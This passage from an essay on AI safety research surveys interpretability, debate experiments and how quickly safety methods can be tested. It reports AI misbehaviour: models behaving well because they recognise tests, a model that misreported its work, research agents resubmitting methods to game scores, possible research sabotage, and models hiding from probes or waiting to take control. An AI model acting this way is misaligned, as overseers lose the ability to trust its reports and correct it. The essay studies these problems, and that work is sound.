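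Gao wants full understanding for two reasons. It would help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. It should also hold up better as AI changes, since people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. He accepts that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work has it, because researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanation of those parts and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, so the field has to begin with less strict ones. He hopes to build a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and to learn from it how to build the next one.

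Google DeepMind in effect replies that ambitious work should be judged like all other work, by its results on tasks. SAE research partly supports this demand, because it too had a measure that kept improving. Gao's measures are better than reconstruction error because they test whether an explanation accounts for what the model does, but they could still reward explanations of behaviour too simple to matter.

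The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind accepts handcrafted inputs that fool a model, such as those in the bracket experiment, as a legitimate test of understanding. But it doubts that findings from tiny models will carry over to large ones, so it asks more of projects that use tiny models. It also wants work to produce results within about ten years, and gives special weight to the chance that very powerful AI arrives in two to five years.

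One reader of Gao's post objected that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that settling for a good approximation would make the ambitious programme hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. They still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. Another reader thought the pragmatic approach was limited because developers who use a probe's output to correct a model may end up training the model to hide what the probe detects. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Nobody has yet shown this for a large model, but the possibility is a good reason to keep some people working on it.

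### What changed in 2026

The original AxBench comparison underestimated how well SAEs work for steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to the test in *Steering LLMs?* with a better procedure for choosing and naming latents, SAEs came close to LoRA. But the new procedure relies on supervision, so it gives up part of what made SAEs attractive. LoRA was also well behind a plain written instruction in the original results, so coming close to it would not have put SAEs first.

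Other evidence made it harder to believe that SAEs find the concepts a model really uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether SAEs recovered them. The conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This confirms the worry about using reconstruction error as a proxy. However, artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations, and the finding covers only three of the four designs, so it doesn't rule out a better SAE.

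Weight-sparse transformers have meanwhile gained users, but they still cannot compete with ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of whole circuits, in OpenAI's coding model and in a small model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that held up on its own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This usefully extends the result of Gao and colleagues, who had explained a few circuits picked for their simplicity. To apply the technique to models in common use, researchers would first have to find a way to rewrite an ordinary model's weights in an equally readable form.

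## Debate, which failed its first tests with human judges

Sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods after about two years of work on language models. Debate, a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, failed its first tests with human judges in 2022 but did better in later ones. It is meant to fix a weakness of RLHF, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If people can't recognise that an answer is false, RLHF will reward the model for sounding right. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the right one.

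### How two models could help a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. Developers train both models to win. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

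The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether the claim holds for real judges and questions.

A judge in a debate has to check only one line of argument. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half of that range and how many are in the upper half. At least one of those figures must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks to see if it is prime.

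Irving and colleagues also described this mathematically. Let H be a check that the judge can do quickly. Without help, the judge can answer a question q only if H(q) is enough to settle it. If one model may propose an answer x, the judge can also settle questions of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x)

and if a second model may reply with y, questions of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y)

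Alice wins if her x survives every reply Bob could make. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never gets a check wrong. In the paper's only experiment, which was much simpler, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program. When the judge could see six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

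Debate has to compete with giving the judge no help and with giving them advice from a single model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people did alone.

### The 2022 studies that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. Fourteen freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. They wrote short arguments for right or wrong answers to questions about the stories and chose up to three supporting quotations for each argument. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help they received.

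About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the team's criteria for being tempting. On these questions, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time, those who also saw the quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and those who saw the quotations and the arguments were right 71.7% of the time. The other questions showed the same pattern, so the quotations helped but the arguments did not. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

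The researchers suspected that the arguments hadn't helped because the writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the counter-arguments too. Otherwise, they were wrong or chose not to answer.

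These small differences were not statistically significant. The arguments seem to have been reasonably good, since the researchers rated a sample above 7 out of 10 on average, with higher ratings for those supporting the right answer. The researchers concluded that debate wasn't a helpful format for reading questions, though it might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden text

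A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with questions from the same collection. The 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters quoted. They could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small deduction from their score.

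The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate did no better than consultancy, at 78% against 80%. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, and it was bad at arguing for wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

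The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1, while one who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies and −1.20 in GPT-4's debates. Human debate was the only arrangement in which the average judge did better than by declaring a coin toss at the start. The comparison was also imperfect, because the team began running consultancies only partway through the project, and the mix of participants changed over time.

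Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then made debate work with models as the debaters. Their main debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that generated 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story. Human judges, who again could not read the story, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

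Khan's team found that more persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues had compared human experts with GPT-4 and suggested that this would happen. Khan's team used different debaters and could have found the opposite, so the result counts as a modest novel success in Lakatos's sense.

### When the judge can see everything

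Hiding the story gives the debaters an artificial kind of expertise. A future AI system may know more than its supervisor, but it may also reason better about information they both have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and it and three other models served as judges.

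Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also worked better than judging without help, except with the weakest judge. But every model did better when it could read the text itself than when it judged a debate. On tasks where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made the weakest judge less accurate.

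Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline, because it forces the adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time. They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden, and the judge was then about as accurate with a single adviser as with debate, or more so. But the judge tended to believe the adviser whether it was right or wrong, whereas an opponent helped the judge catch wrong answers. This matters in training because rewarding a model's mistakes may make them more common.

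Consultancy resembles one common use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. The experiments are artificial in that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while the rate of wrong answers in ordinary use is usually far from half.

### What changed between failure and success

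The table lists the studies on reading questions. Accuracy can't be compared across rows because the judges worked under different conditions.

| Study | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
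| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% unaided |

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for their better result: longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a wider knowledge gap between judge and debaters. Later experiments give little support to the first two. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

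*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Its other comparisons suggest that judges gained mostly from hearing both sides. On easier questions, accuracy was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so replies may have helped there. These experiments mostly used AI judges. Longer debates might matter more if models learned to use the extra turns well.

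The debaters' skill mattered. Human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. But skill alone doesn't explain why debate failed in the 2022 studies, since their writers produced decent arguments.

The judge's access to the text is the most convincing explanation. Parrish's judges could look at the story, and the quotations led them to the relevant parts, so arguments had less to add. Khan's team also found that its AI judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the arguments gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead.

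The two studies also used different baselines. In 2022, Parrish's team compared debate with showing judges the same quotations without the arguments, which was a demanding baseline. In 2023, Michael's team compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Debate might have looked better in the 2022 study if it had been compared with that adviser, and worse in the 2023 study if the baseline had been judges who could skim the story.

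The 2022 studies were a fair test of whether arguments help people who can consult the source themselves, and later work broadly confirms that arguments add little in that case. But the studies did not properly test whether debate helps a judge who depends on experts for information. Parrish and colleagues said in the first paper that their result was not strong evidence against debate in general. The studies did not justify dropping the method.

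### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A more serious objection to debate came from experiments that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran at OpenAI. They had people debate tricky physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing one mistake that neither debater could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

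*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to show that x is not prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. If he has to challenge one range, he will pick the wrong one 999 times out of 1,000 and lose even though he is right.

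Irving's original theory avoided this difficulty by giving the honest debater almost unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced the number of steps the honest debater needs from exponential to polynomial, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, that could be a drop from 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, to 100², or 10,000.

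Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. He can say that each of the 1,000 ranges has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is badly wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the factor is either.

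The guarantee depends on what the researchers call stability, which roughly means that a true answer has a supporting argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its parts. Alice's argument about x isn't stable, since a difference of 0.1% in each range decides whether x is prime. An honest debater would need a stable argument, and it isn't clear how often hard questions in science have one.

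The new rules answer a specific objection while keeping the idea that an opponent makes lying harder. But the guarantee is a theorem about idealised debaters, and language models may not debate as well as the theorem requires. Michael and colleagues saw little obfuscation in their own debates, but this is only mildly reassuring because those debates were about short stories, where a debater can often expose a lie with one quotation.

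### Results from 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for debate. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a single adviser defended its own solution, so it did not have to argue for an answer it had judged incorrect. This was a harder test for debate than the earlier ones in which researchers assigned the adviser's answer.

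Debate won with three of the five combinations of models and made no significant difference with the other two. Where it won, it raised a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 points, depending on the models and instructions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues say that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

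A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further replies again made no measurable difference. In the terms of the 2018 theory, this result supports the step from "there is an x" to "for every y", but not the many further steps that would let a judge settle far harder problems. A developer who wanted only the demonstrated benefit could stop after one critique and save money.

The evidence from human judges is thinner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries, and the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.61% afterwards (p = 0.028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, so the data give this claim no real support. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements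 to declines. Comparing judges' beliefs before and after the debates can't show whether a single adviser would have helped them as much.

Debate now has a rival of its own, in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a shared answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average with the weakest judge, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. Scalable oversight is about judges who are much weaker than the systems they supervise, so the result with the weakest judge is more worrying for debate, though it comes from a single pair of debating models.

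### From stories to supervising stronger systems

Debate deserves further research because its early failure had an identifiable cause, it later succeeded with different debaters, and it has now beaten a stronger baseline on some tasks where the judge has all the information. This work took fairly few resources by the standards of AI research, although Michael's team needed nearly a year to design and run its study.

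Developers would need much better evidence before relying on debate. They want to know whether it keeps systems honest when those systems are more capable than any human judge, and reading questions are only a proxy for that. A person can establish the right answer by reading a short story in full, and software can confirm a quotation, but a supervisor may have no similar way to check a new scientific claim. The models in these experiments had also had safety training that encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at deceiving judges than a badly aligned model would be. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became more capable.

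*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. It considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The safety argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors. The reading experiments bear mainly on the second claim, and only indirectly, because they measured whether judges found the right answer, not whether the debaters had become honest.

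## How fast AI methods can be tested, compared with other sciences

AI researchers can run most experiments in hours or weeks, although Michael's team needed nearly a year to find out whether debate helps human judges. People who doubt rival methods can argue that this speed makes long protection unnecessary, because a good rival should soon produce good results. On this argument, astronomers had to be patient with Copernicus because the decisive observation, stellar parallax, took 295 years, whereas AI researchers can quickly get results that bear on the property they care about.

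The argument fails if the experiments are slow, if they measure the wrong thing, or if the decisive experiment costs too much.

### How long a test takes in four fields

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that can train a small language model with a new safety method in about 30 minutes. Developing a new vaccine has commonly taken a decade, although the mumps vaccine of the 1960s took about four years. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) recalls hearing an exaggerated claim early in the COVID-19 pandemic that nobody had ever developed a new vaccine in under a decade. Physicists and geologists can wait even longer for results.

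| Field | Example of a test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Training a small model with a new safety method | About 30 minutes |
| Medicine | Taking a new vaccine from the laboratory to the public | Often a decade, but about a year for COVID-19 |
| Particle physics | Building the Large Hadron Collider and finding the Higgs boson with it | 18 years (1994 to 2012) |
| Geology | Waiting for an earthquake that scientists had forecast at Parkfield, California | 19 years (1985 to 2004) |

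The table's comparison is a little unfair to the other sciences because it lists the shortest step in machine learning and the longest step in each of the others. Chemists can often check within a day whether a compound blocks an enzyme, but finding out whether it helps patients takes years, and most drugs that enter human trials fail.

Virologists had candidate COVID-19 vaccines very soon after the virus's genetic sequence appeared online in January 2020. Donoho writes that all the remaining friction came from politics, regulation, manufacturing and public outreach. That leaves out the clinical trials, which could show whether a vaccine worked only after enough volunteers had caught the disease. Faster computers would not have shortened that wait. So before comparing AI safety with drug development, we need to know whether a 30-minute training run is more like a laboratory test or a clinical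 trial.

### Why machine learning moves quickly

Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, attributes machine learning's speed to three practices: researchers share data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on public challenges with an agreed score and a leaderboard. In a field with all three, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it.

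Progress slows if researchers don't share data, don't share code, or have no defined task. Netflix once offered $1 million for better film recommendations, but the teams did not widely share their code, so others could not build on it. Medical researchers often can't share patients' data. And if researchers share data and code but nobody has defined a task, they have no score to improve. Psychologists have struggled to share data and code. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication effort in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced.

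Donoho makes a good case that AI experiments are fast, but some of his examples are reasons to distrust quick verdicts. He points out that random tweaks can win a close competition by luck. He also describes working with a biologist when Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, was new. At one meeting they wondered whether they could trust it, and a few meetings later the biologist told him nobody would take their data seriously without it. Donoho studied several competing programs and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to pick up.

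Donoho suspects something similar happened with neural networks. AlexNet, a deep network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and researchers then put a lot of effort into building on it. He argues that other designs, easier to explain and cheaper to run, could have achieved the same jump in accuracy, and might have attracted that effort if someone had entered them. Nobody can test this now, but if he is right, fast sharing can also entrench an early winner, because everyone quickly builds on the same method.

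AI safety lacks some of the practices Donoho describes. Developers of the most capable models rarely share their training code or data, so outsiders can't, for example, rerun the training that made GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive.

### Automated researchers and ten safety failures

The best evidence that safety research can move quickly comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave AI agents the whole cycle of proposing, training and testing. These agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three human researchers were based at Anthropic. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

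For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed earlier research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agent posted the result on a forum the others could read. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general ability.

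The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only on the easy benchmarks.

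For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the people earned $150 an hour. Excluding the cost of graphics processors, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, or roughly $6 for each of the 150 or so methods they tried. That total is less than the $1,200 a person could earn for developing one idea.

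Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, against about four human ideas per failure. This imbalance is larger than in the earlier example, where the worse method won because it had 100 trials against 4. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general ability, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the people. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

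The agents mostly refined established techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more novel methods, the results were at least as good on the benchmarks. In Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Rapid searches can therefore find unusual methods, but researchers may have to ask for them explicitly. Otherwise, the established methods get most of the extra tuning and their rivals fall further behind.

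Some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Whether quick experiments beat better reasons

Some people even argue that fast experiments matter more than a good theory. Their usual example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm lets a model act and then makes successful actions more likely. If the algorithm changes the model too much at once, the evidence it has gathered no longer applies, and performance can collapse.

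Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, sets an explicit limit on each change. It maximises

average of ρ · A, subject to average KL(π₀ ‖ π) ≤ δ

where π₀ is the policy before the change and π the policy after it. For each action, ρ is its new probability divided by its old one, and A is how much better it turned out than expected. KL measures the difference between two policies, as in RLHF, and δ is the limit. There is a mathematical argument for such a limit, but enforcing it requires calculations that are expensive for large networks.

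Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a simpler device called clipping. Their algorithm, PPO, maximises

average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and A is 1. Raising the action's probability by 50% then earns 1.2, the same as raising it by 20%, so the algorithm has no reason to go further.

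Schulman and colleagues chose tests that needed little computation so that they could try many versions of their algorithm, PPO. They used seven simulated robotics tasks and scored each version on a scale where random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The best version with clipping scored 0.82, the best with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and a version with neither scored −0.39. PPO beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all of these tasks, and later became a standard way to fine-tune language models.

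In the comments on *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*, a post about how few experts understand their own field, one reader called PPO "less principled" than TRPO but better in practice. The reader suggested that researchers might gain more from learning to run experiments very fast than from building deeper theories. The post's author replied that somebody first had to work out that large changes were the problem, and that a person trying random fixes would probably have invented neither algorithm.

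A bigger problem with the example is that the standard PPO software contained nine details that its paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified these in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They tested both algorithms with and without such details on three simulated robots, training at least 80 models for each average in the table.

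| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The implementation details usually made more difference than the choice of algorithm. With the same details, TRPO was clearly better than PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Walker2d and about equal on Hopper. PPO without clipping did about as well as ordinary PPO on Humanoid, though it scored 13% lower on Walker2d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a later catalogue of 37 details that researchers needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

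Fast iteration was still fairly useful here, since trial and error is a good way to find such implementation details. PPO was also simpler, which matters to anyone training a large model. But the quick comparisons had shown which software scored higher, and many people took them as evidence that clipping was the better idea. It took about three years for a careful study to separate the effect of clipping from the effect of the implementation details. Supporters and critics of a safety method could easily make the same mistake about its core idea.

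Researchers have since returned to the problem that TRPO addressed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that clipping checks only the sampled word, which gives a noisy estimate of how much the whole policy has changed. If a word's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, ρ is 2, far outside the range, though the model has hardly changed. If a common word falls from 80% to 65%, ρ is about 0.81, which is inside the range despite a much bigger change. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the problems that can follow, including a model that stops exploring new answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, other researchers have had promising results with methods even simpler than PPO.

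People could make a similar case for RLHF, which became useful long before more theoretical approaches to alignment. But its critics mostly worry about how it will work on more capable systems, and even fast experiments on today's models can't settle that.

### Four reasons why safety is hard to measure

Car makers can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen in a real crash. Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety worked the same way, but in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes), he gives four reasons why it may not. All four concern the gap between a proxy that researchers can test now and the property they want.

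He calls the first the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times before investigators established that he had been doping. Suppose researchers change a model's training and then catch it deceiving people less often. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at judging when researchers would catch it.

A model may behave well while people can still shut it down, and differently once it has a real chance to take control. This is called the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, whose daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. Karnofsky compares it to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Investigators could test the cars on the road, but nobody should test an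 AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over.

The other two problems concern future systems. When Karnofsky wrote, models weren't advanced enough to show the behaviour he was most worried about, such as manipulating people, so studying them was like studying human medicine only in mice. Even if researchers make human-level systems safe, they may learn little about systems far beyond human ability. He compares preparing for those systems to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

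AI models used to be too limited to show some of the behavior that safety researchers wanted to study. This "lab mice problem" has become less severe. Researchers can now study deception in models that really deceive, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own work. Testing safety methods for systems far beyond human ability is still as hard as it was.

Running more tests doesn't help much if they all share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new training method is equally likely to make models honest or merely good at spotting tests. Honest models pass a test 95% of the time, and models that spot tests pass it 90% of the time. One pass raises the probability that the method works from 50% to only about 51%. If the tests were independent, a hundred passes would raise it above 99%. But a model that spots one test will probably spot similar ones, so the hundredth pass adds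 almost no evidence. Passing a single harder test, which models that spot tests pass only half the time, would raise the probability from 50% to 66%.

Better proxies are possible, though. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' improvements carried over to other benchmarks when the agents optimised several varied benchmarks, but not when they optimised only one. These results are good evidence about how present-day models behave in tests like these. However, the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, which a developer would also need to know.

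### Models that recognise tests

Karnofsky's first two problems were mostly hypothetical when he described them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published evidence that they had become practical problems. The two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider a set of anti-deception rules before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

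Taken alone, that is a very impressive result for a new method. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. The researchers could not determine from this experiment how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

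Later models have given more cause for concern. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved well partly because they recognised tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of tests. This precaution is sensible, but it only catches awareness that researchers can detect.

Bad results on safety tests are easier to trust than good ones, since a model usually has more reason to hide misbehaviour than to fake it. Quick tests can therefore show that a safety method is poor sooner than they can show that one is good. The established pipeline's good results are open to the same doubt, so a rival may score lower partly because it hasn't taught the model to recognise tests.

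Karnofsky suggests that interpretability research might help, as might using other AI systems to improve supervision. Sparse autoencoders are an example of the first and debate is an example of the second, and both did badly in early tests. If researchers had dropped every method that lost a quick comparison, they might have abandoned the work needed to make such comparisons reliable.

### When the decisive test is slow or expensive

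Even a good measure may not quickly show whether a rival method works well, because some tests are informative only on large models or over long periods. Chen and colleagues used models with roughly two to seven billion parameters for their main experiments. When they moved to models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, they ran 12 agents on each for a week.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score in Petri to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released, using only about 2,400 training examples. However, the agent was optimising that same Petri score, and the early version had already had some safety training. To keep the experiment cheap and fast, they let the agent change only the training data, not propose new training methods. The result is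 promising for established methods, but the experiment could not have tested a rival technique.

Methods that change how developers build a model from scratch are even more expensive to test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A developer can try DPO on a finished model, but testing whether weight-sparse transformers work at GPT-4's scale would require training a new one. Few funders could pay for that even once, especially since sparse models need much more computation to reach the same ability.

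Rare failures are also slow to measure, because ruling them out takes many runs. If a failure happens with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers who want to be 95% confident that the rate is below p therefore need about 3/p runs without a failure. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs for each version of each method they test. At 30 seconds per run, one machine could finish in ten and a half days. If the failure appears only after an agent has worked on a task for two days, the test would take one machine about 164 years, or a thousand machines two months.

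Chen and colleagues expect this to become a general problem. They warn that harder failures may appear only during work that lasts days, so safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, and finding short tests that reliably predict the results of long ones. Both would help, but researchers would still have to run some of the long experiments to check the predictions.

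Choosing the right test can also take much longer than running it. Training linear probes never required much compute, but researchers took about two years to compare sparse autoencoders with them thoroughly. They took about six years to establish how much debate depends on what the judge can see. Faster computers would not have shortened either delay much.

### Which rivals quick experiments can settle

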